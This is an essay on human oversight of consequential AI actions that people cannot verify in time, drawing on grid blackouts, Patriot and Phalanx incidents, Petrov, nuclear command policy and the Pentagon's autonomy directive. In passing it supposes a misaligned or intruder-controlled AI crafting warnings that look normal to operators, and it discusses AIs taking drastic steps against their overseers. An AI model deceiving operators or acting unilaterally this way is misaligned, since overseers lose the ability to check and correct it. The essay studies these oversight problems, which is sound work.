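# Accepting consequential AI actions whose justification humans cannot follow in time

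## What it means to accept an action nobody has had time to understand

Human oversight of AI usually rests on the assumption that a person can examine a system's reasons before it does something important. This assumption fails when the system proposes a consequential action and the chance to take it will pass before anyone can work through the reasons, sometimes within seconds or minutes. People must then decide whether to allow the action without having seen for themselves that it is justified. Soldiers, pilots, stock exchanges and governments faced versions of this problem long before modern AI. In AI research, it is part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways for people to judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

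In a hypothetical case, an AI system runs the cyber defenses of a national power grid. It reports that an attack is spreading through the computers that control the substations, and that operators must cut off one region within 90 seconds to keep the attack from reaching the rest of the grid. The whole region would lose power, including its hospitals. The report is based on millions of log entries and an analysis of the attackers' code, which experts would need days to check. The engineer on duty has only a one-page summary and a countdown. These would look the same whether the AI is right, has mistaken a software fault for an attack, has been fed false data by an intruder, or is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims other than those its developers or users intend.

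The 90 seconds are the engineer's *decision window*, the time from when an action is proposed to when it is too late to take it. *Following* the justification would mean working through the reasons well enough to see for oneself whether they support the action.

Apart from the cyberattack, the case is close to real events. The cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Slides from the Electric Power Research Institute, EPRI (2025), show that in the last stage, 2.2 gigawatts of generation in southern Spain dropped out in 20 seconds. The trade outlet Enlit reports that the peninsula's complete electrical separation came six seconds later. A panel of 49 experts took until March 20, 2026, almost eleven months, to explain the cascade. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from the association of European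 grid operators, ENTSO-E, says the panel attributed it to a combination of oscillations, weak voltage control and generator disconnections.

Cutting off a region can also be right. The North American blackout of August 2003 spread from Ohio to eight northeastern states and Canada. *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported investigators' conclusion that the utility FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. FirstEnergy had not understood the state of its own network. So the engineer in the invented case cannot assume that doing nothing is safe.

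### Why a justification may be out of reach

People may be unable to follow a justification because they have too little time, there is too much material, or the ideas are beyond them. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

Someone who lacks only time could follow the reasons if they had longer. Anything that gives them more time helps, including a *holding action*, a limited and reversible step that delays the need for a final decision. In the grid case, the engineer might cut the data links into the region but leave the power on, if that would slow the attack. Studying likely emergencies beforehand also helps.

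Sometimes the problem is the amount of material, even though each piece may be easy to understand. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes an AI system that takes in intercepted signals, imagery and records of people's movements and produces a list of targets for a person to review. No reviewer, however able, could go through the data at the speed of the operation. A larger staff could divide the work or examine a sample, but neither would help much within 90 seconds.

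The same piece offers a parallel from outside AI for ideas the reader cannot understand. Microsoft employed engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and, to satisfy Pentagon rules, had "digital escorts" in the United States enter the engineers' changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers they supervised and often did not understand what they were entering. An extra hour per change would have helped them little. Microsoft could have hired better-qualified escorts, but once an AI system surpasses every human expert in its field, no better-qualified person exists. For this reason, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists such systems among the reasons to doubt that human supervision can keep pace.

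In the grid case, experts could understand the justification, but there is so much material that they would need days to review it, which is longer than the decision allows. If the attack exploited a weakness that no engineer yet understood, days would not be enough, and experts reviewing the action after the event would lack the same knowledge they lacked before it.

### Explaining, checking and relying on a record

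A person who cannot follow a justification may still be able to rely on an explanation, a check or a record of success. An explanation is the system's own account of its reasons, and it can be short and clear but false. A check tests whether the conclusion holds, and a person can do this without understanding the reasoning. For example, the engineer could phone a substation and ask whether the equipment there is misbehaving. A record of success is evidence about the system's past, and it bears on the present action only to the extent that the present resembles that past. Pilots rely on such a record when they obey a collision-avoidance alarm.

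On the night of March 22, 2003, a US Patriot missile crew in Kuwait had some explanation for what their system reported, some means of checking it and some reason to trust it, but they still shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs what happened. The battery's radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The symbol served as their explanation. It appeared because the aircraft's flight path matched software criteria that the inquiry later judged far too broad. The crew then checked by sending a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but they got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. Their training had taught them to trust the system, and they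 fired, within their rules of engagement.

The check was weaker than it must have felt to the crew, because a missing reply was already one of the characteristics Patriot used to identify hostile missiles. They were partly looking at the same evidence twice. Waiting to fire would have helped more, since the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

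As The Cipher Brief piece points out, a human reviewer who redoes the machine's work gives up the speed that was the reason for using it, while one who does not redo it contributes much less. A quick reviewer can still do a sanity check, which catches errors that look wrong at a glance. The piece considers this check to be of real value but notes that it does not verify the machine's reasoning.

### Four ways of accepting

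Accepting an action means using one's own authority to let it stand, which a person can do without believing everything said in its favor. The engineer may doubt the report and still cut the region off, judging that wrongly leaving it connected would be worse than wrongly cutting it off.

People can accept an action before it is proposed, during the decision window, or after the event:

- *Advance authorization* is permission, before the event, for a class of actions under stated conditions. The grid company's board decides in spring that the AI may disconnect any one region when it detects an attack of a specified kind.
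- *Approval in the moment* is a person's yes to one particular action inside the decision window. If the engineer gives no answer, the region stays connected. This is *human in the loop* in the strict sense: nothing happens until a person approves it.
- A *veto window* is a short period in which a person can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead by itself. If the engineer gives no answer, the region goes dark.
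- *Ratification* is approval after the action, which makes the action the approver's own. The region is already dark, and the board either adopts the decision or disowns it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out ten levels of automation that cover arrangements like these, as part of a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts, ignoring the human. Approval in the moment is level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human agrees. The veto window is level 6, where the human has a limited time to object. At level 7 the computer acts and then always informs the human. Ratification requires at least level 7, because at level 8 the computer informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only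 if it decides to, so the human may never learn that there is an action to ratify.

The scale has no level for advance authorization, because it describes how a human and a machine share a single decision, and an authorization covers a whole class of decisions. Once the board's permission is in force, the grid AI may run at level 6, 7 or higher. Humans made their choice earlier, on the day in spring when somebody wrote down the conditions.

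In *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) adapts the same scale to weapons, using five levels. The ideal is the level at which a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. Further along the scale, the program chooses the target and a person must approve it, and at another level the person has only a restricted time to veto it.

How much approval differs from a veto is debatable. Chiodo and colleagues model the human as an outside source that a computation queries, and they classify arrangements by how far the human's answer can change the result. In "trivial monitoring", a person can only let the output through or stop it. Their example is a driver who receives one suggested route and may take it or ignore it. In an "endpoint action", the person makes one real choice among options at the end, and in "involved interaction", person and machine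 exchange information repeatedly. By that test, the engineer has the same role under approval as under a veto, because in both cases the engineer can only allow the action or stop it. The two differ in what happens when the engineer is unsure, distracted or away from the desk. A real choice between cutting off the region, cutting only its data links and waiting would give the engineer a larger role, but would take longer to make.

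### How long the windows are

Which of the four ways is available depends first on how much time there is. The shortest windows are in trading. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes measurements by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill of races on the London Stock Exchange, in which fast trading firms go after the same small price difference. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) covers events that are far slower than these races but still very fast for a person. It counts 1,461 price jumps of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds across 100 US stocks in 2021, and traces many of them to brief shortages of buy and sell orders, which human traders can cause as well as machines. Staff have almost no chance to step in before a jump ends, whoever starts it.

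The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) sets out the times for pilots. The times for a US President facing a warning of nuclear attack are only estimates, from the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

| Setting | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trading: race for one price difference | 79 microseconds on average between the winning order and the first losing one; most often 5–10 | NBER |
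| Trading: sudden price jump | Under 1.5 seconds from start to finish | Henrichs and colleagues |
| Collision avoidance | Instruction 15–35 seconds before closest approach; pilot must respond within 5 seconds, or 2.5 if the instruction strengthens or reverses | FAA |
| Missile defense: Patriot crew, 2003 | About one minute | Ministry of Defence |
| Nuclear warning | Missiles arrive in about 30 minutes, or half that from submarines nearby; the President has under 10 minutes by some analysts' estimate | Congressional Research Service |
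| Nuclear warning: tighter estimate | At best 2–3 minutes to weigh options | NTI |

In the trading rows, nobody can approve or veto anything in the moment, so people can only authorize actions in advance or ratify them afterward. With a minute, a person can say yes or no but can hardly follow a long argument first. The nuclear case combines ways of accepting an action. The President approves in the moment, but chooses from war plans that others prepared beforehand and, according to the Congressional Research Service, can ask for a new one only if time permits.

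These time limits result partly from earlier choices. The President has only minutes because the United States keeps the option of launching its missiles before incoming ones destroy them. The Congressional Research Service points out that missiles on submarines might survive an attack, so a President could also decide to wait. In computer security, attackers are shortening the time available. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited in the Cipher Brief piece, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known use in an attack fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026.

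### What makes an action consequential

Speed is a problem only when the action is consequential, meaning that the harm or benefit at stake is large, people cannot undo it, or it affects many of them. The average race on the London exchange earns its winner about two pounds, and nobody needs to follow the reasons for a trade that small. The Cipher Brief piece similarly distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions, contained from uncontained effects, and narrow from broad consequences. It objects to any blanket rule that treats the repair of an isolated computer like a lethal strike.

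An action can have some of these features without the others. The Patriot shot killed two people and could not be reversed. The Iberian blackout hit two whole countries, but operators restored power within 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Reversing an action also may not reverse its effects. The engineer in the grid case can reconnect the region the next morning but can do nothing for a patient whose ventilator stopped overnight. Permission for a class of actions can be consequential even when no single action in it is. NBER's digest puts the yearly total from such trading races at about $5 billion across the world's stock markets.

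### Six answers, and the questions that divide them

People who have thought about such actions, or had to live with them, have arrived at six main answers:

- Refuse: nobody should approve a consequential action until some person has followed its justification, even if waiting sometimes costs a great deal.
- Authorize in advance: responsible people should fix the conditions calmly beforehand, as armed forces do for weapons that must fire within seconds.
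- Stop automatically: a *circuit breaker*, a rule that halts automated activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, should give people time to think, as it does on stock exchanges.
- Act first and ratify afterwards: someone should take the emergency step and then answer for it, as governments do under emergency powers.
- Trust a proven record: people should obey a system that has been right often enough in the past, as pilots obey collision-avoidance alarms.
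- Accept what other machines have checked: people should rely on computer-verified proof, or on methods such as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner.

Two more drastic proposals would remove the dilemma, one by handing such decisions entirely to AI and the other by slowing events until people can keep up.

Supporters of these answers disagree on four questions. The first is when acting is better than waiting, given the chance that the AI is right and how bad each mistake would be. Those who refuse and those who authorize in advance disagree mainly about this. The second is what a person can add in the seconds available, because a veto that nobody can use sensibly protects no one. The third is whether a judge who cannot follow an argument can still pick the right answer, as debate requires. The fourth is whether good behavior in ordinary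 cases carries over to emergencies. If it does not, a long record is little help in judging the grid AI's request to black out a region.

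## The case for refusing

On the strictest view, nobody should take a grave action until an accountable person has understood the reasons for it. The argument has three steps:

1. A grave act needs someone to answer for it, meaning a person who can give the reasons to the people it harmed and take the blame if the reasons were bad.
2. Nobody can answer in this way for reasons they never grasped.
3. So if no accountable person has understood the reasons, the default is not to act.

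An engineer who followed this rule in the grid case would leave the region connected. The view holds even if the AI is usually right. Suppose it were right nine times in ten, and the engineer disconnected the region on its advice the one time it was wrong. The engineer could tell the families of patients who died that the odds had looked good, but not why anyone had believed this particular attack was happening.

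The first two steps show that something is wrong with acting on reasons nobody has understood, but they do not establish that inaction should be the default. A supporter of that default must also believe that holding back needs less justification than acting, and most of the problems with the view start with that belief.

### Who answers for a machine's decision

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signaled their surrender, and asks who is to blame. The programmers could not predict what a system that learns from experience would do, and may have warned the buyer about this. The commanding officer did not choose the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths,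 and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it, and that the makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning may have neither. This supports the claim that nobody can answer for what they never understood. But Matthias did not recommend refusal, because giving up such machines seemed unrealistic to him. He concluded that society would have to face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

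During the 2010s, campaigners and diplomats began to demand "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, usually without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defined it by two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires that the system's behavior can be traced to at least one designer or operator who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

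A system can meet both conditions even if nobody follows the reasons for a particular action. Tracking would require the grid AI to choose differently if a hospital in the region had no backup generator, assuming the company's board would too. Tracing would require an engineer or board member who knows how the system detects attacks and how it fails. Nobody would have to read the log entries during the 90 seconds. Defined this way, meaningful human control supports the demand that someone be answerable, but it also allows people to give permission in advance.

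The grid company also holds power over people who never chose the AI, and some philosophers see this as the problem. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that people have reason to accept public decisions partly because they can understand how officials reach them and can take part. An opaque algorithm might produce better decisions and still weaken that reason. Danaher doubts that either restricting the algorithms or helping people keep up with them would succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

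In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those with power over them use it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them. An explanation that satisfied only the engineer would not meet this duty. But the public does not need its explanation within 90 seconds. In spring the company could publish its rules for disconnecting a region, and in autumn it could publish the evidence for a particular disconnection.

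### The rule for nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to adopting the strict view in their policies on nuclear weapons. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Because the promise includes "informing" those decisions, it covers the warnings and assessments that reach the President as well as the launch order. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association fact sheet that collects the nuclear powers' statements, quotes this wording.

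China joined the United States on a narrower version in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents agreed that people must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons." In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. Congress also chose narrower terms in the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision.

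The American rule has remained in place after a change of government. In May 2026 the Trump administration told a review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both in informing the President's decisions and in carrying them out. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet lists similar commitments from Britain, France, India and Pakistan. China wrote in November 2025 that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. Russia told the 2026 conference that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. In December 2024, however, it had opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it.

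In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to extend the principle beyond nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The two leaders and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that they gave no time frame.

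All these commitments concern a human's presence or control, which is less than the strict view requires. A President who approved a launch after glancing at an AI's summary would be in the loop without understanding the reasons for it. Governments also have not agreed on what the terms mean. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, finds little clarity about "human-in-the-loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the Biden–Xi statement a valuable first step but see only modest progress among nuclear-armed states since 2024.

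Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, considers the rule necessary but insufficient. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he warns that AI may shorten the time for judgment and give commanders ready-made options. He also warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine over themselves. This tendency is *automation bias*, in which people accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, adds that errors can spread unnoticed through complex systems whether or not humans remain in the loop.

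A case from conventional war suggests why human presence may not be enough. The US military used AI to help identify targets in its 2026 war against Iran, which greatly shortened the targeting process. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) discusses the dangers of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence, and counts among them what happened in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, when a strike hit an elementary school and killed over 150 people.

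If governments followed the strict view, they would have to change more than their use of AI. A President has only a few minutes after a nuclear warning, far too little time to work through the evidence, so nobody could properly order a launch on the strength of a warning alone. Kimball does want the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

### Stanislav Petrov's five minutes

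Supporters of human control often cite the night of September 26, 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center south of Moscow. Shortly after midnight, the computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov, who had no authority to fire anything, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine, and they would have had only minutes to respond.

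Petrov reported a malfunction after about five minutes, according to the account he gave David Hoffman of the Washington Post in *"I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut"* (1999). He had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He was an engineer by training and did not trust the satellite system, which was new. Ground radar showed nothing. In a later BBC interview, *Stanislav Petrov: The man who may have saved the world* (2013), he recalled that the system had rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and found it suspicious that the warning had passed so many layers of checks so quickly.

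The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it looks, because ground radars cannot detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack. Petrov's other reasons for doubting the alarm were better, and they came from knowing how wars start and how new equipment behaves. Nobody could have worked out that night why the satellite system had reported an attack. Investigators later concluded that its sensors had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flare of rocket engines. Agahi notes that technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and suggests that AI could help operators recognize a faulty sensor.

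Petrov followed the strict view in refusing to vouch for an attack he could not confirm himself. But he also reported a malfunction he could not confirm, and told the BBC he had thought the odds were about even that the attack was real. If it had been, his report would have used up some of the few minutes his superiors had to respond. People remember the case because he was right, so it cannot show how often such doubts are right. Petrov had doubts because the warning looked odd. An AI system that was misaligned or controlled by an intruder, and that knew what officers expect an attack to look like, could produce a warning that did not look odd.

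### What AI developers ask of their models

AI developers have to decide what a model should do when it sees a reason for a drastic step that its overseers cannot check. Anthropic gives its answer in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The company grants that Claude might have good evidence that defying its overseers would be for the best, and that people with the same evidence might agree. But people do not have that evidence, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI they can rightly trust on the evidence they do have. It therefore wants Claude to voice its concerns or decline to continue, and not to take drastic steps on its own. Anthropic accepts that this rules out defiance even when defiance would be right.

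The constitution also covers less dramatic situations. Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, since pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. Because waiting can hold up the work, Claude should also look for ways to keep going, such as by making its choices clear and easy to reverse. In the grid case, a model following this advice might propose cutting the data links first.

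In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value. Under these terms, a model that saw a reason its overseers could not check would explain the reason to them and let them decide. Under the September 2025 edition, models working on their own were already supposed to agree beforehand on the scope of their work, including which side effects are acceptable and when to stop and check in.

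These principles restrain a model from overriding people, but they do not settle whether the engineer should say yes. If the company's board has authorized the AI to disconnect a region, the AI is not overriding anyone by doing so, even though nobody has understood its reasons.

### When holding back does the harm

If the engineer in the grid case waits, and the attack is real and spreads, patients in other regions will die, and their families can demand reasons too. The engineer understands the case for waiting no better than the case for acting. So if grave choices require someone who understands the reasons, neither choice meets that requirement, and it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

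A supporter of refusal can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people believe this about strangers, but it is less convincing for someone whose job is to protect the grid, just as it would be for a lifeguard who did not try to save a drowning swimmer.

Another reply is that waiting keeps the choice open. A country with surviving submarines can still retaliate tomorrow, but it cannot take back a launch. This doesn't hold for the engineer, who can no longer contain the attack after 90 seconds.

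Refusal also protects against manipulation. An intruder who can feed the AI false data and create a sense of urgency could get the engineer to black out a region without attacking it. If operators never act on reasons they have not followed, this trick fails. But a real attacker can exploit the same rule by moving faster than people can understand. Refusal is therefore most convincing where waiting leaves the choice open, or where the action would be the worst outcome. Both conditions hold for a nuclear launch on a mere warning, but neither holds in the grid case.

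### The person who takes the blame

A rule that requires human approval can also leave people to take the blame for actions they don't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, even though the control panel had misled them. A light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

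The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 has some of the same features. A test car running Uber's self-driving system struck her as she crossed a road. US investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. They also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but so were the people who had made her the last safeguard.

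The engineer in the grid case could easily end up in the same position. With a one-page summary and 90 seconds, the engineer can add little to the AI's decision, but the log will show the engineer's name. A strict supporter of refusal can accept this, because someone who approves an action without understanding the reasons for it does not meet the standard. The objection is stronger against the human-in-the-loop rules that governments have adopted, because an approver can satisfy those rules without understanding the decision.

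It also casts doubt on the idea that people must follow the reasons for an action to answer for it. The board members who bought the AI, chose its settings and decided how many engineers would work the night shift had months to think. They can answer for relying on the system and for the conditions under which it may act, even if they could never have followed its analysis of this attack.

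## The case for authorizing in advance: military doctrine

Supporters of advance authorization would leave the real decision to the grid company's board, which had months to think, rather than to its engineer, who has 90 seconds. They hold that people should use their judgment while they design a system, test it and order its use, and that the permission they give then should cover the moments when nobody has time to think. Armed forces have worked this way for decades, because the crew of a ship under missile attack does not have time to discuss each missile.

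### A gun that picks its own targets

The US Navy has used Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from close threats, since 1980. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a commander authorizes the crew to use the gun to defend the ship, and an operator normally controls it directly. If more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track and engage, the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. The Navy has used Phalanx in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen.

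Nobody approves individual shots in automatic mode. The operator decides only whether there are too many threats to handle by hand, which a person can judge in a few seconds. Engineers decided much earlier how the gun would distinguish a missile from anything else.

The gun has been involved in accidents, though Horowitz describes its record as safe. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff, hitting the Missouri with several rounds. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target, after an officer gave the order to fire too early. Nobody died in either accident. In both, people had cleared the gun to fire when a friendly ship or plane was in its path.

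### Why supporters reject the "loop"

Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. He thinks that describing humans as in or out of the loop misleads people, because it suggests constant supervision that even ordinary weapons lack. He wants an accountable person to make an informed decision before anyone uses force.

Horowitz's first example is a future missile that uses an AI vision system to look for its target where the enemy has cut communications. A commander has authorized the use of force, and once an operator launches the missile, nobody can call it back. Horowitz thinks humans make the same decisions here as when they launch today's radar-guided missiles, and that the new missile just has a smarter seeker. He considers an uncrewed aircraft with permission to hunt enemy bombers a harder case. There the human decision is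 the commander's order to send the aircraft on the mission, and the commander is accountable for what it does. An autonomous tank would be harder still, because it could encounter so many kinds of targets and circumstances. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield is, the easier autonomous weapons are to justify. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where American policy does require a human in the loop.

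The human decision covers more in each successive example. The operator who launches a missile has a particular fight in mind, while the commander who sends out the aircraft may know little about what it will find. Horowitz can identify who is accountable in each case, but the commander's decision is less informed than the operator's.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He imagines soldiers who see a white van and know only that someone has linked a white van to a threat. Whoever decides, human or machine, may miss a real threat or kill innocent people, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Santoro argues that commanders and lawmakers should settle this trade-off beforehand, because individual soldiers under pressure will not settle it consistently. He thinks operators should watch for signs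 that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in its pattern of attacks, rather than try to overrule single decisions.

Critics object that combat is too varied for rules written in advance. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, one stressed person is unlikely to do better. But this reply only compares the model's guess with the person's, and leaves out the option of holding fire when neither is reliable. Santoro also assumes that the operator knows nothing the system doesn't, whereas Stanislav Petrov knew how a real American attack would probably begin.

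### The Pentagon's directive

The United States adopted rules for autonomous weapons in 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), it was the first country to publish such a detailed policy. The U.S. Department of Defense issued a new version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), in January 2023. In the commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original, calls the new version the policy's first major update.

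The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not all aircraft of a given model. An officer who sends a missile after four particular bombers has therefore approved an attack in the moment, while one who releases a weapon to find any bomber of that model has authorized a class of attacks. The directive also covers operator-supervised weapons, which select their own targets but give the operator a veto window in which to stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable.

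Many weapons fit more than one definition. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a gun system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its category depends on the mode it is in.

Designers must ensure that all these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate" or mention a human in the loop, which Horowitz says was deliberate. Even so, a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive, a human operator had always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Officials who interpret the directive so differently could grant very different permissions under it.

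The directive also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt to it. The risk of unintended attacks must be acceptably low while the mission still succeeds. This conflicts with the strict refusal view that the safest weapon is one that never fires.

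Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews.

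The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons, such as Phalanx, that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. The targets must be equipment, not people. These weapons still go through the ordinary tests and legal review, which Horowitz considers enough because militaries have used such defenses for decades.

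Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the senior reviews are. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say whether any weapon had passed.

### A rewrite and a new command

In June 2026 Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted that week. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

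Congress may also write parts of this policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would make the senior reviews a legal requirement and define what human judgment requires, including a way for operators to stop a weapon and a record of how it chose its targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

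Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a separate organization for these weapons. Peniston (2026) reported the announcement on September 30 in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. The new organization would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would set up its own component.

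A November 30 memo directs the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work on October 1, 2027. The command will work with industry to quickly build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) adds that a new combatant command needs authorization from Congress, although the memo allows Hegseth to delegate existing powers if Congress does not authorize it.

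These plans change who prepares autonomous weapons more than who may release them. The 2023 directive requires combatant commanders to keep each weapon within the uses officials approved, and this would apply to the new commander too. But a command whose job is to field weapons quickly will send reviewers more of them and want answers sooner.

### When Eisenhower delegated nuclear weapons

Presidents have also given advance permission to people. In May 1957, Dwight Eisenhower authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without a fresh order from him, and they received detailed instructions at the end of 1959. The time to respond to a Soviet attack might have run out before anyone could reach him, because the attack could have killed him or destroyed his communications. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, later published the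 declassified papers.

Under the instructions, commanders could use this permission only in response to an attack, and only when there was clearly no time to get a decision from the President or whoever had taken over. The permission ended as soon as they could reach either one. Commanders also had to make sure they did not act by accident or on false information.

Eisenhower still worried that someone further down the chain of command might do something foolish, and he disliked having the arrangement on paper. Officials also feared how allies would react if they learned of it. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own.

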